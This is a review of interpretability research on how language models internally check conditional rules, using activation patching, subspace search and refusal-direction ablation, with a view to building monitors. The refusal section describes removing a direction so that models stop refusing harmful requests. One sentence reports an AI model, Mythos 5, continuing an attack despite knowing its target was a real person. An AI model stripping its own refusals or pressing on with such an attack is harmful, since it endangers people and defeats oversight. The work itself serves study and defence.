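Zhang and Nanda recommend using a difference between two scores because it cancels out the effects of components unrelated to the choice. For example, a component that made all animal names more likely would raise the scores for "dog" and "cat" equally and leave LD unchanged.

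The formula doesn't work for the prompt with both changes, because that donor gives the same answer as the base and the denominator is close to zero. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore relied mainly on the flip rate, the share of items for which the patch changes the answer from one word to the other. They counted a flip only if the two words had a combined probability of at least 30%. Otherwise, a patch that disrupted the computation could count as a success by leaving "cat" slightly more likely than "dog" when both were unlikely.

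### Where the verdict sits

In Gemma-3-4B, working in English, the verdict first appears at the number's position. Patching there flipped the answer most often at layer 14 (83% of cases) and layer 15 (75%). It had no effect by layer 20, by which point the information had moved to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

At the last position, layers 20 to 22 behaved as the table predicts for a verdict. Copying from the prompt with both changes flipped the answer in 97% to 100% of cases, and copying from the changed-mapping prompt never did. At layer 23, copying from the changed-mapping prompt flipped the answer in 99% of cases and copying from the prompt with both changes never did, as expected of a layer that carries the answer word.

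The sharp boundary between layers 22 and 23 also suggests how the model finds the word. Each patch replaced everything at the last position with the donor's activity, including anything the donor's swapped rule had left there. Yet after a patch at layer 22, the answer still followed the base prompt's rule. The model must therefore have retrieved the pairing of truth values and words from earlier positions in later layers, when it already had the verdict. By the standards set out earlier, the verdict is localized, causal and separable, since an experimenter can reverse it and leave the rest of the rule working.

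Thavarasa and Sukumar set their criterion before running the 18 combinations. They would pick the layer where the changed-outcome prompt flipped the most answers. At that layer, the prompt with both changes had to flip at least 60% of answers, and the changed-mapping prompt no more than 20%. Seventeen of the 18 passed. Across all of them, a changed truth value flipped the answer 96% to 100% of the time, and a changed mapping flipped it 0% to 2% of the time.

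The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the prompt with both changes flipped 57% of answers instead of the required 60%. This seems to be a side effect of how the layer is chosen. In Qwen, the changed-outcome prompt works almost equally well across many consecutive layers, so a difference of one item can decide which layer counts as best. For Tamil that was layer 25, but at layer 23, where the verdict is clearest, Tamil passes like the other languages. The experimenters kept the original count.

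The three models share this order of events but differ in its timing.

| Model | Layers in total | Verdict clearest at | Answer word takes over at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 21–22 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 27 | 29–35, depending on language |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23 | 30 |

In the two larger models, several layers lie between the verdict and the word. The changed-outcome prompt still flips the answer in all of these layers, but the prompt with both changes works less and less well, averaging between 0% and 55%. So the change from verdict to word is gradual, and a monitor for the condition placed a few layers too late would pick up a mixture of the two.

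Two control patches show that not just any disturbance at these layers flips the answer. In Gemma-3-4B, activations from an unrelated prompt with the same truth value flipped about 4% of answers, and random vectors of matching size flipped about 2%. To narrow down what the patch was changing, the experimenters patched only a single direction that they had fitted to the truth value. This gave a recovery of 0.67, compared with 0.03 for a random direction of equal length. In the worked example, a recovery of 0.03 would leave LD at +3.76, with "dog" still 43 times as probable as "cat". One direction out of thousands therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the effect.

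### Other conditions and other answers

Thavarasa and Sukumar also varied the condition, mostly in Gemma-3-4B, using five rules: thresholds of 3, 5 and 7, membership of the set {2, 3, 5, 7}, and whether a letter is a vowel. For all five, copying from a prompt with the opposite truth value flipped every answer at the best layer, while copying from unrelated prompts flipped at most about 6%. The set rule is informative because no single threshold can express it. The result was the same in Qwen for the set and vowel rules.

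However, these tests can't distinguish the verdict from the answer word, because they used only the changed-outcome prompt, which changes both, and didn't include the swapped rules. For the thresholds of 3 and 7, the best layers were 27 and 29, well past the point where the answer word took over under the standard rule. But the flip rate was already at least 97% from layer 21 onwards for every condition, which is what a verdict in the same place would produce.

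The experimenters also never copied a verdict from one condition's prompt into another's. Each of the five conditions has a band of layers where patching works, but the model might represent "true" for the vowel rule differently from "true" for the number rule. The verdict keeps working when the words attached to it change, but nobody yet knows whether it can be reused across conditions.

That second kind of generality has better support because the experimenters tested it with the full set of prompts. They replaced the animals with two pairs of policy words, block/allow and flag/approve. Gemma-3-4B obeyed the rule 98.4% of the time. At layer 20, the changed-outcome prompt flipped 99% of answers, the prompt with both changes flipped 94%, and the changed-mapping prompt flipped none. The boundary again fell between layers 22 and 23. Thavarasa and Sukumar point out that this closely resembles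 a rule companies use, "if the order total exceeds the limit, flag it; otherwise approve". However, the prompts still compared a bare number with 5, the model only printed the word "block" without blocking anything, and nobody in the prompt wanted a different outcome.

Longer answers made little difference. When each answer was two tokens long, as with "snow leopard" and "tree frog", the flip rates were 99%, 94% and 2%. Another version used three outcomes to test whether the signal has to be a yes or no. The answer was "dog" for numbers of 5 or more, "cat" for 2 to 4, and "cow" for 0 or 1, and the experimenters rotated the three words instead of swapping two. The same layers carried information about which of the three cases applied, with flip rates of 100%, 98% and 0%. A shop's refund policy also has three outcomes if it offers a full refund, store credit or nothing, depending on an order's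 age.

### A verdict or just the number?

The four prompts separate the condition's truth value from the answer word, but not from the number being compared, because 7 goes with "true" and 2 with "false" in every pair. The middle layers might therefore carry the number itself and leave the comparison to later layers. The three-outcome result doesn't rule this out, since a model that carried the number forward would pass that test too.

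Thavarasa and Sukumar give two reasons for thinking that the model passes on the condition's truth value rather than the number itself. Patching at the number's position has no effect by layer 20, and the direction fitted to the truth value recovers two-thirds of the swing. Neither is conclusive. The patching result shows that the information has left the number's position, but not what form it took when it left. The recovered swing is stronger evidence, but a direction fitted to separate large numbers from small ones could look much the same as one fitted to the truth value.

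They describe, but did not run, an experiment that would settle whether the middle layers carry the result of the comparison or the number itself. A donor prompt could have the rule "greater than 3" and the number 4, while the base prompt keeps "greater than 5" and the number 7, so the condition is true in both. If the middle layers carry the result, copying their activations from donor to base will change nothing, because "true" replaces "true". If those layers carry the number, the later layers will compare 4 with 5 and the answer will change to "cat".

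An earlier experiment makes the verdict more plausible. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) tested whether models that learn a task from examples infer an answer before putting it into the examples' words. It patched activations between a run that used the labels "true" and "false" and one that used "cat" and "dog". The models then gave the answer inferred in one run in the other run's words, most reliably when the patch was in a narrow band of layers. This suggests that models can hold an answer in a form that doesn't depend on its label, although the tasks had no explicit "if" and "otherwise".

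A monitor can read "condition not met" directly from a layer that encodes it. If the layer encodes only "45 days", the monitor also needs the 30-day limit, and it can't detect that the model is about to get the comparison wrong.

### Looking for a switch for the action

A switch for the action would be an internal signal that means "give the answer for the false branch", whatever that answer is. Reversing it would turn "dog" into "cat" under one rule, "fox" into "owl" under another, and a refund into a refusal under a third. Thavarasa and Sukumar call this step routing. They searched for the signal in two ways, both in the late layers, where the answer word becomes dominant.

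In one search, the experimenters looked for attention heads that specialize in routing. They patched heads cumulatively, at each step adding the one that moved the answer furthest, once with the changed-mapping prompt and once with the changed-outcome prompt. The two resulting lists were nearly the same, although they should differ if some heads are devoted to routing, because those heads should respond mainly to a changed mapping. In Gemma-3-4B the first five heads were the same and in the same order, and in Qwen all six were the same. In Gemma-3-12B the lists shared nine of ten heads.

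In Gemma-3-4B, patching three of these heads produced 80% of the effect of patching all the late-layer heads, and two of the three were in layer 23, where the answer word takes over. The results for Gemma-3-12B were harder to interpret. Patching all its late heads gave a recovery of only 0.09, while patching a selected group of ten gave 0.58, so some heads apparently cancel out the effects of others. The conclusion about that model therefore rests on the other search.

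They also compared the heads with those that Gemma-3-4B uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of the ten main heads for that task were among the heads that choose between "dog" and "cat", and none were in the layers that carry the verdict. The last step of obeying a rule may therefore use a general mechanism for producing words. As they note, this is weak evidence, because heads that produce names are in late layers anyway.

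The other search looked for a direction in the residual stream, using a reduced version of distributed alignment search, a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Ordinary patching replaces the whole vector h at a position. This method replaces only the part that lies along a few learned directions, which together make up a subspace. With a single direction q of length one, the patched vector is

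h patched = h base + [(h donor − h base) · q] q

The bracketed term is the difference between the donor and the base along q, and the patch moves the base by that amount along q. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only q, to maximize how often patches from a swapped-rule prompt produce the swapped answer.

Thavarasa and Sukumar trained subspaces of one, two, four and eight directions on 48 "dog" and "cat" items, then tested them on 32 new ones. The patch produced the swapped answer every time, in all three models and at every subspace size. In a larger test of Gemma-3-4B with 100 new items, it did so 98% to 99% of the time. On these figures alone, a single direction appears to control which branch the model takes.

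Then they applied the same subspaces to prompts that used "fox" and "owl". The answers flipped at most 1.3% of the time in Gemma-3-4B and never in the other two models, with at least 462 items for each. When none of 462 items flip, a true rate above about 0.7% is unlikely. They also applied the English subspace from Gemma-3-4B to "dog" and "cat" prompts in other languages, where it flipped 97% to 100% of answers in Tamil and 99% in Chinese. So the subspace still worked when the rule was written in another language, but not when the two answer words changed.

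### Why the transfer test decides the matter

A little algebra shows how a direction can be perfect on one pair of words and useless on another. Suppose, as a simplification, that no layers come after the patch, so that a word's score is the product of the final vector h with a fixed vector w for that word. Adding some vector v to h then changes the difference between "dog" and "cat" by

change in LD = (w dog − w cat) · v

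If v points the opposite way to (w dog − w cat) and is long enough, the answer always changes from "dog" to "cat". The same v changes the score difference between "fox" and "owl" by (w fox − w owl) · v, which is close to zero unless (w fox − w owl) resembles (w dog − w cat).

A direction like this favors "cat" over "dog" and has no connection to the rule. It would still pass any test that used only those two words, including one in Tamil, because the words are the same there. A true switch for the action would also pass, so telling the two apart requires a new pair of words, and the learned directions fail on it. Thavarasa and Sukumar note that without this test, they would have wrongly concluded from their perfect score on the trained pair that all three models contain such a switch.

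Earlier work had already given reasons to distrust a perfect score from a trained subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching such a subspace can work through a normally dormant pathway. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reached a perfect score even on models with random weights, although they needed more flexible mappings than the linear directions used here.

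The algebra fits the Gemma models better than it fits Qwen. The experimenters estimated the direction that separates the two answer words and measured its cosine with each learned direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The cosine was 0.27 to 0.39 in Gemma-3-4B, 0.15 to 0.37 in Gemma-3-12B and only 0.01 to 0.09 in Qwen. The Gemma figures are well above what two random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. But even at 0.39, the answer-word direction makes up only about 15% of the learned one, measured by the squared cosine. That is too little to support the experimenters' description of the Gemma direction as "largely answer-readout". Nobody knows what the learned direction represents in Qwen. The failure to transfer occurs in all three models.

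Some learned subspaces do pass tests of this sort, which makes the failure more informative. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how models keep apart different versions of the same fact, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. Using the same search method, they trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as paintings, beliefs or the past, to control which version the model reports. The subspace also controlled which version the model reported in the other kinds of context, scoring 0.71 to 0.89 on their transfer index across three model families, well above random subspaces.

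The comparison is inexact because the main items drew their answers from the same four colours in every kind of context. They therefore tested transfer to new framings, not new vocabulary, which makes the result more like the transfer to Tamil than the failure on "fox" and "owl". The colours did vary from item to item, though, and a direction that only favoured green over blue would have failed whenever they were red and brown, so training may have favoured a more general subspace in a way that it didn't for the first "dog" and "cat" subspaces.

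### Training on two pairs of words

This points to a gap in the first transfer test. If a general switch and a direction tied to "dog" and "cat" both score 100% in training, training could find either one, so the search could miss a general switch even if one exists.

Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore trained a new subspace in Gemma-3-4B on "dog" and "cat" together with "block" and "allow". A direction that works for both pairs is more likely to be the shared switch, if there is one. A single direction flipped every test item from both pairs. Neither that direction nor the larger subspaces flipped more than 0.9% of 114 items on "fox" and "owl".

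One direction can work for two unrelated pairs without being general. In the simplified algebra, adding "more cat, less dog" to "more allow, less block" gives such a direction. Each part shifts its own pair and has little effect on the other.

The joint subspace transferred somewhat to "flag" and "approve", flipping 0%, 46%, 7% and 32% of answers with one, two, four and eight directions. The experimenters attribute this to similarity in meaning, since "flag" is close to "block" and "approve" to "allow". The erratic results support that explanation, because a real switch should keep working when the subspace grows from two directions to four. But the experimenters used only two training pairs. Training on dozens would leave much less room for word-by-word solutions, and nobody has yet tried it on this task. They also searched only linear directions at one layer in each model, so a switch could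 exist elsewhere or in a more complicated form.

A model might represent the action abstractly without using that representation to produce its answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports something similar for function vectors, which are compact activations that make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly unrelated when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Other vectors encoded the concept more consistently across formats, but they came from largely different attention heads. Similarly, even if the signal that drives the answer isn't general, a general "take the other branch" signal could exist elsewhere in the model.

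With white-box access, reversing the verdict worked for animals, policy words and longer phrases because the model then produced the right word itself, whereas reversing the action required a direction fitted to the words in use. Thavarasa and Sukumar predict that an intervention fitted to "refuse" would stop working if the prompt used "decline" instead, which would also limit how far steering of refusals can generalize. They have not tested this on a real policy.

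### How far the result reaches

The result rests on three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, because only the companies that own the strongest models can patch their activations. The earlier work on inferring an answer before wording it included Llama-3.1-70B, which is some evidence that larger models also work in this order. But even that model is far weaker than today's leading ones, and all of these models had to answer immediately. A model that writes down its verdict as it reasons might never have to pass the verdict through one position in a few layers.

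The eight worked examples are another difference from ordinary use. A model could infer the rule from the examples rather than from the sentence that states it. System prompts usually include few examples or none, and the experiment did not test a version without examples.

Each combination of model and language also had only one run. This matters little for ordinary patching, which gives the same result each time on fixed items, and results agreed closely across 18 combinations. It matters more for the trained subspaces, because training from different starting points can produce different ones. This may partly explain the inconsistent transfer to "flag" and "approve."

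The rule always had the form "if, otherwise", and the experiment included no "unless", "only if" or negated conditions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to assume these would work the same way. The study had six small open models complete phrases such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models chose the right word 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. The negation still moved their scores in the right direction for at least 95% of the prompts, so it had an effect inside the model.

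When Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in the later layers, accuracy on the negated phrases rose to between 64% and 69%. Late attention heads had been overriding a partly correct computation by promoting words commonly associated with the subject, such as "fly" for "bird". The phrases test general knowledge rather than obedience to a rule, and models that reason before answering handle simple negation much better. But if a small model processes "no refund unless the order is under 30 days old" the same way, a monitor could detect the correct answer in the middle layers shortly before the model gives the wrong one.

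Compound conditions are also untested. A rule might allow a refund only if the order is under 30 days old, the software is unopened and the customer has a receipt. The model could check each requirement and combine the results into one before choosing its answer, or it could let each result affect the answer separately. If it combines them, a single patch to the combined result would reverse the decision. Otherwise, when an order is too old and the customer has no receipt, the model might still refuse the refund after a patch to the result for the order's age.

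The prompts also contained nothing that competed with the rule. The number was in plain view, nobody lied about it, and the model had not learned in training to prefer or avoid answering "dog" or "cat". A refund assistant, by contrast, has to find the date in an order record, read a customer's account of why the date is wrong, and write a reply of several sentences, perhaps while calling payment software. A model doing this could form the correct verdict in its middle layers and still issue the refund, just as Mythos 5 continued its attack while correctly answering that its target was a real person.

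## Checking the finding on other tasks and with other methods

The "dog" and "cat" experiment came from one team using one kind of rule. Its main result was that an experimenter can change the condition without changing how the model words its answer. Similar results on several other tasks make this finding more convincing. But some of this work also shows that a model can check a condition in more than one way, which makes any single patch harder to interpret.

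### A condition that moves from one list to another

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave models a list such as "bus, peach, scooter, phone, pen" and asked for the fruit. To answer, a model has to apply the condition "is this a fruit?" to the items. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, which is far larger than the models in the "dog" and "cat" experiment.

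They traced the condition to one ingredient of certain attention heads. A head computes a query vector q at the position where it writes, and a key vector k at that position and each earlier one. If d is the length of these vectors, the share of the head's attention that goes to position i is

share for i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / (sum of exp(q · kⱼ / √d) over all positions j)

The head therefore copies mostly from positions whose keys match its query. In the filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues describe, for example, the query at the end of the prompt encodes "fruit" and the keys encode what each item is, so the head copies from "peach".

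To test this, they took the queries from a prompt asking for a fruit and patched them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. If the queries carry the condition, the model should name the fruit in the new list, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. It did so 86% of the time when they patched 79 heads together, fewer than 2% of the model's heads. The rate was still 80% when the original list had no fruit, so the queries weren't just carrying information about a particular fruit.

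The condition also still worked when the language or list format changed. The experimenters had located the heads using objects, and the same heads worked 84% of the time for people's professions, 50% for their nationalities, and only 4% for words that rhyme. None of the conditions was a numerical threshold like the one in the refund rule.

A filter head encodes the condition to check for each item, whereas the middle layers in the "dog" and "cat" experiment seem to encode the result of the check. For the refund rule, a filter head would encode "under 30 days old?" and not "this order is too old". Filter heads may not be involved in the refund rule at all, because it needs a yes or no about one order. Disabling them cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5% when the model had to pick an item from a list, but accuracy stayed at 98.6% when it had to say whether the list contained a type of item, such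 as a kitchen appliance.

### Two routes to the same answer

Patching the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that a model that has already read the question can test each item as it reads it and store the result as a match flag at that item's position. At the end, it would only have to find the flagged item.

They checked this by replacing the activations at every item with activations from neutral text containing the same word, which keeps the word's meaning but removes any flag. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. They also arranged the activations so that only one item, a wrong one, carried a flag. When the question came first, the model consistently chose that item, as long as they also patched the end of the prompt in the early or middle layers.

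The two routes can operate together. Queries from question-first prompts still worked 40% of the time in question-last prompts, so the model had partly prepared the filter heads even when it relied mainly on flags.

System prompts usually state the rule before the case, which resembles the question-first format. A support assistant might therefore judge an order's age when it reads the date and store the verdict at the date's position. The "dog" and "cat" prompts also put the rule first, and the verdict first appeared at the number's position, as this account predicts.

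If a developer repeats the refund rule after the customer's message, the model could use both routes. Changing the query at the end might then have no effect, because a flag at the date still marks the order as too old. A failed patch at one site therefore doesn't show that the site has no role, and someone trying to force a refund might have to change both the query and the flag.

### Circuits for logical rules

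*A Implies B* (2024), a study by researchers at Purdue University and Google, used problems that look more like written rules. In a typical problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the question is about C. The model had to write a short proof, and the experiments focused on the proof's first word, which in this example should be "A".

Gemma-2-9B relied mainly on four groups of attention heads acting in sequence. The first group located the rule that the question was about, and the second moved this information to the position where the answer begins. The third picked out the relevant facts, and the fourth selected the fact to cite. The researchers tested a circuit of 13 such heads by freezing all the other heads at their values from a prompt that asked about E, so that only the 13 could respond to the real question. The model kept 94%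 of its normal preference for the right answer. When they also froze any one of the four groups, it kept at most 17%.

This supports the idea that models look up a rule, check the facts and choose a word in separate steps. However, the final heads choose which fact to cite, not whether to permit something. The steps were also less sequential in the larger Gemma-2-27B, where some fact-checking heads affected the output directly. Tiny three-layer models trained only on these problems reached nearly perfect accuracy with the steps mixed together, while Gemma-2-9B reached about 83%. So a model can follow a rule reliably without separate parts for each step.

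Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 11 kinds of logical rule. They replaced the activations for each part of the prompt with averages, one layer at a time. This had the largest effect in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the logical expression, and in late layers for the question. The order was the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the layout of the prompt.

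The facts still affected the answer after the model had used them. Restoring a correct fact in the late layers could push a wrong answer back towards the right one, and this effect tended to be larger for harder rules. With a refund rule that has several requirements, the model might likewise return to the order's date after forming a verdict, which would make a patch to the verdict alone less effective. Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that a model solved in both the original and the altered version, so their account describes successful reasoning. For Mistral-7B with the facts first, these were 35% of the problems.

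In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) found a signal for which rule to apply that can work with new words, which the search for an action switch did not find. The prompts contained three-word patterns in which the last word repeated either the first word or the second. Given two words and no examples, Gemma-2-2B repeated the first word 1% of the time. When Wessel copied in the outputs of 16 heads from a prompt with ten examples of the first-word pattern, the rate rose to 56%. Copying from examples of the second-word pattern raised the rate of repeating the second word from 8% to 73%.

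In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the heads that carry the rule worked about equally well whether or not the two prompts shared any words. Transfer was only partial in the other two models. The signal also depended on later heads to copy the word. In Gemma, adding a vector that summarized the rule raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel disabled those later heads. A reusable signal for choosing between rules is therefore possible, but these rules only determine which earlier word to copy, which is a simpler choice than whether to refund or decline.

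### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

A model may also store a compact version of the rule itself. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models instructions such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly". They saved the activations at the instruction's last token, then patched them into a prompt containing only the animal and a filler token. The right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next words, so the activations at the end of the instruction hold a usable summary of the task. The researchers call this summary an instruction vector.

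Patching two layers together generally had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each one alone. Patching one layer at a time, as Thavarasa and Sukumar did, could therefore miss layers that matter only in combination. The instructions were not conditional, so it is still unknown whether the summary of a conditional rule stores the condition and the actions separately.

For rules learned in training, the clearest patching evidence comes from small models. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on invented profiles meant to follow rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The models broke the rules more often when the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the name in an early layer. When they copied an early layer's attention output from a sentence that triggered a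 rule into one that didn't, the models became more likely to give the first sentence's answer.

So a trained rule can also depend on reading its condition at an identifiable place. But the copied activations might have carried "builder" rather than "the name is Bob". Bruijns and colleagues acknowledge that the patch doesn't isolate the condition, and the experiment didn't include anything like the swapped-rule prompts that separated "false" from "cat".

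They also found that the order of training affects where a model reads the condition. For one group of models, rule-breaking profiles made up a constant 40% of the training data. For the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total. After further training on only rule-abiding profiles, both groups broke almost no rules when writing freely. But the second group depended more on attention in the first layer and broke fewer rules when a prompt directly triggered one. So two models can behave alike in ordinary use but read a condition in different places, and a map of where one model reads it may not apply to the other.

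In a related experiment, models learned to copy the first or last item of a string, and how separable the two tasks were varied with how training went. When models learned both tasks together, disabling one attention block cut accuracy to 52% on one and 43% on the other. When one task dominated early training, disabling the same block cut accuracy to 2% on one task but left the other at 99%.

### Directions that open an unused pathway

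Experiments that patch only a fitted direction, rather than a whole activation, risk activating the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues warn about. Suppose that the activation's value along a direction u differs between old and new orders, but no later layer uses it. Changing the value along another direction, w, would change the decision, but that value is the same for old and new orders. Both directions have length one and are at right angles, and the donor's activation minus the base's is 2u.

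A search that is free to choose any direction might settle on q = (u + w)/√2. The formula for patching along a direction then adds

[(2u) · q] q = √2 q = u + w

The patch moves the model along w and changes its decision, although no real order would do that. Patching the whole vector adds only 2u and has no effect. This suggests comparing the effect of patching the fitted direction with that of patching the whole vector at the same site. If the direction has a much larger effect, it is probably using a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues show that searching for several directions at once doesn't remove the problem.

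Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a search can match any network to any algorithm if it puts no limit on how the network's activations may correspond to the algorithm's steps. A sensible control is to run the same search on a model with random weights. If it also finds a "refund switch" there, finding one in the real model is little evidence that the switch exists.

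The main evidence for a separate verdict in the "dog" and "cat" experiment came from patching whole vectors, which largely avoids both problems. Claims based on fitted directions need these checks.

### Sites whose effects depend on each other

When a model has redundant routes, a site can look decisive when patched in one direction and irrelevant when patched in the other. Suppose a model has two routes for detecting an old order, and either one is enough to make it decline. The table gives invented values of D, the score of "refund" minus the score of "decline", when an experimenter patches only one route.

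| Patched route comes from | Rest of the run has a new order | Rest of the run has an old order |
|---|---|---|
| New order | +4, refund | −4, decline |
| Old order | −4, decline | −4, decline |

Making this route register an old order lowers D by 8 in a run with a new order but has no effect in a run with an old one. The difference between the two effects is the interaction. An experimenter who tried only new orders would conclude that the route controls refunds, but an adversary with an old order would achieve nothing by changing the route.

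In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that a common form of patching, which puts an altered activation into an otherwise normal run, always combines a component's own effect with its interaction. They measured both in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" sentence-completion task. Restoring one head in an altered run raised the score for the right name by 2.58, but removing its normal activation from a normal run lowered the score by only 0.29.

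Groups of heads interact too. Patching all 144 of the model's heads with altered activations did less damage than patching only the 26 in the known circuit, because the other heads help when the circuit is intact but favour the wrong name when it isn't.

The remedy is to patch in both directions and then patch several sites together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show that interactions tend to shrink when the two prompts are very similar, so two requests that differ only in the order's age are a good place to start. The result may still change when the prompt includes a long plea from the customer.

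### Components that matter without carrying the decision

A component can pass several tests and still not carry the decision. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks such as adding or subtracting clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling five heads damaged performance on these problems. The heads contained readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's own activations over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage.

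Quirke then copied that head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which made the answer that addition would give 3.4 times as probable. Copying them from another subtraction prompt made that same answer 3.8 times as probable, so the patch was moving general context between prompts, not the operation. In the main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed all the earlier tests, but none passed this one.

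These failures don't prove that the models lack a portable signal for the operation, since Quirke tested only selected heads and the signal could be elsewhere. The method can also miss a signal when the prompt opposes it. A vector known to carry a comparison task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A system prompt gives explicit instructions, so a vector that works on a refund request alone may fail when the refund rule is added.

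A circuit can fail when the subject of the prompts changes only slightly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists seven pairs of prompt variants for which the circuit found on each variant failed on the other. In three of those pairs, one for each model, the only change was from people's names to letters. The circuits still shared many components, so overlap alone isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. None of the arithmetic tasks produced such a pair, which is mildly encouraging for a rule about dates.

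### A checklist for the refund rule

Each row of the table gives a test for a suspected gate in a refund assistant, the result that counts as passing, and the strongest claim an engineer could then make.

| Test | Passing result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe at the site | It tells old orders from new ones in unseen requests | The information is present there |
| Disable the site | Refunds stop depending on the order's age, but replies remain coherent | The model needs the site for these requests |
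| Patch the whole vector between a 12-day-old and a 45-day-old order, in both directions | The decision reverses both ways, and unrelated donors have little effect | The site controls the decision for these requests |
| Use a donor whose rule refunds only old orders | The decision follows the order's age and not the donor's answer | The site carries the condition and not the reply |
| Use a donor with a different threshold, so that the age changes but the verdict doesn't | The decision stays the same | The site carries the verdict and not the age |
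| Compare a fitted direction with the whole vector, and repeat the search on random weights | The direction has no unexplained extra effect, and the search fails on random weights | The direction is probably part of the model's normal mechanism |
| Patch several sites together | The joint effect is close to the sum of the separate ones | These sites don't hide or replace one another |
| Reword the rule, then try the record rule | The patch still works, and better than matched controls | The gate is reusable across the rules tested |

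An engineer who wants to monitor one fixed refund rule could reasonably skip the last row if the other tests use the full system prompt and realistic requests. A monitor for every rule in the prompt also needs the last row, tested with many more than two rules. The verdict in the "dog" and "cat" experiment passes the tests on whole vectors and swapped rules, but Thavarasa and Sukumar did not try a different threshold or move a verdict between conditions. Filter heads do better on reuse, since they work across lists, languages and several kinds of condition, but their role in yes-or-no decisions seems small.

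## Refusal and other conditions learned in training

Developers train conditional rules into a model's weights, including one to refuse if the request is harmful. Harmfulness is a much vaguer condition than an order's age, and refusals usually come in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Early experiments on this rule seemed to find the single switch that was missing from the "dog" and "cat" experiment, but later work has divided it into several parts.

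### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the formatting tokens that follow the user's message. For each layer and token position, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They then kept the vector r that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

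To remove the direction, they subtracted whatever part of each activation h lay along it. With r̂ standing for r scaled to length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a direction, r, in each model's activations that controls refusal. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing when r was removed at every layer and position. Adding r at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

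This comes close to a gate. The direction is localized, it can cause or prevent refusal, and it works for many kinds of harmful request. But the method has the same weakness as patching between orders of 12 and 45 days. The harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, so r could represent the judgment that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse, or just the opening words of a refusal. The yoga reply doesn't show which, since a model already set to refuse might make up a reason.

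A second experiment suggests that written guidelines can make some models refuse even without the direction. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights so that no component could write along r, then tested the models on 159 harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of them with no system prompt, but with only 22.6% under its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. In Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, the system prompt made little difference. Further tests suggested that the prompts' content doesn't fully explain this contrast, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

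*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks a capability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to the rest. Steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. But removing directions left several components of refusal in place. The paper explains these results as a shared core plus parts that shape the style of each kind of refusal. An engineer who finds one vector that induces refusal therefore can't assume that removing it will disable every refusal.

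### Separating harm from refusal

An experimenter could find out whether a signal in the refund assistant follows the order's age or the decision by looking at the assistant's mistakes, such as a refund on a 45-day-old order. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the equivalent mistakes for harm, which are harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

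One study compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. At the end of the request, activations were grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful requests closer to other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they were grouped by the model's response, with accepted harmful requests closer to other accepted requests. Removing the formatting tokens made models refuse harmful requests much less often, so at least some of the decision to refuse probably forms at those tokens.

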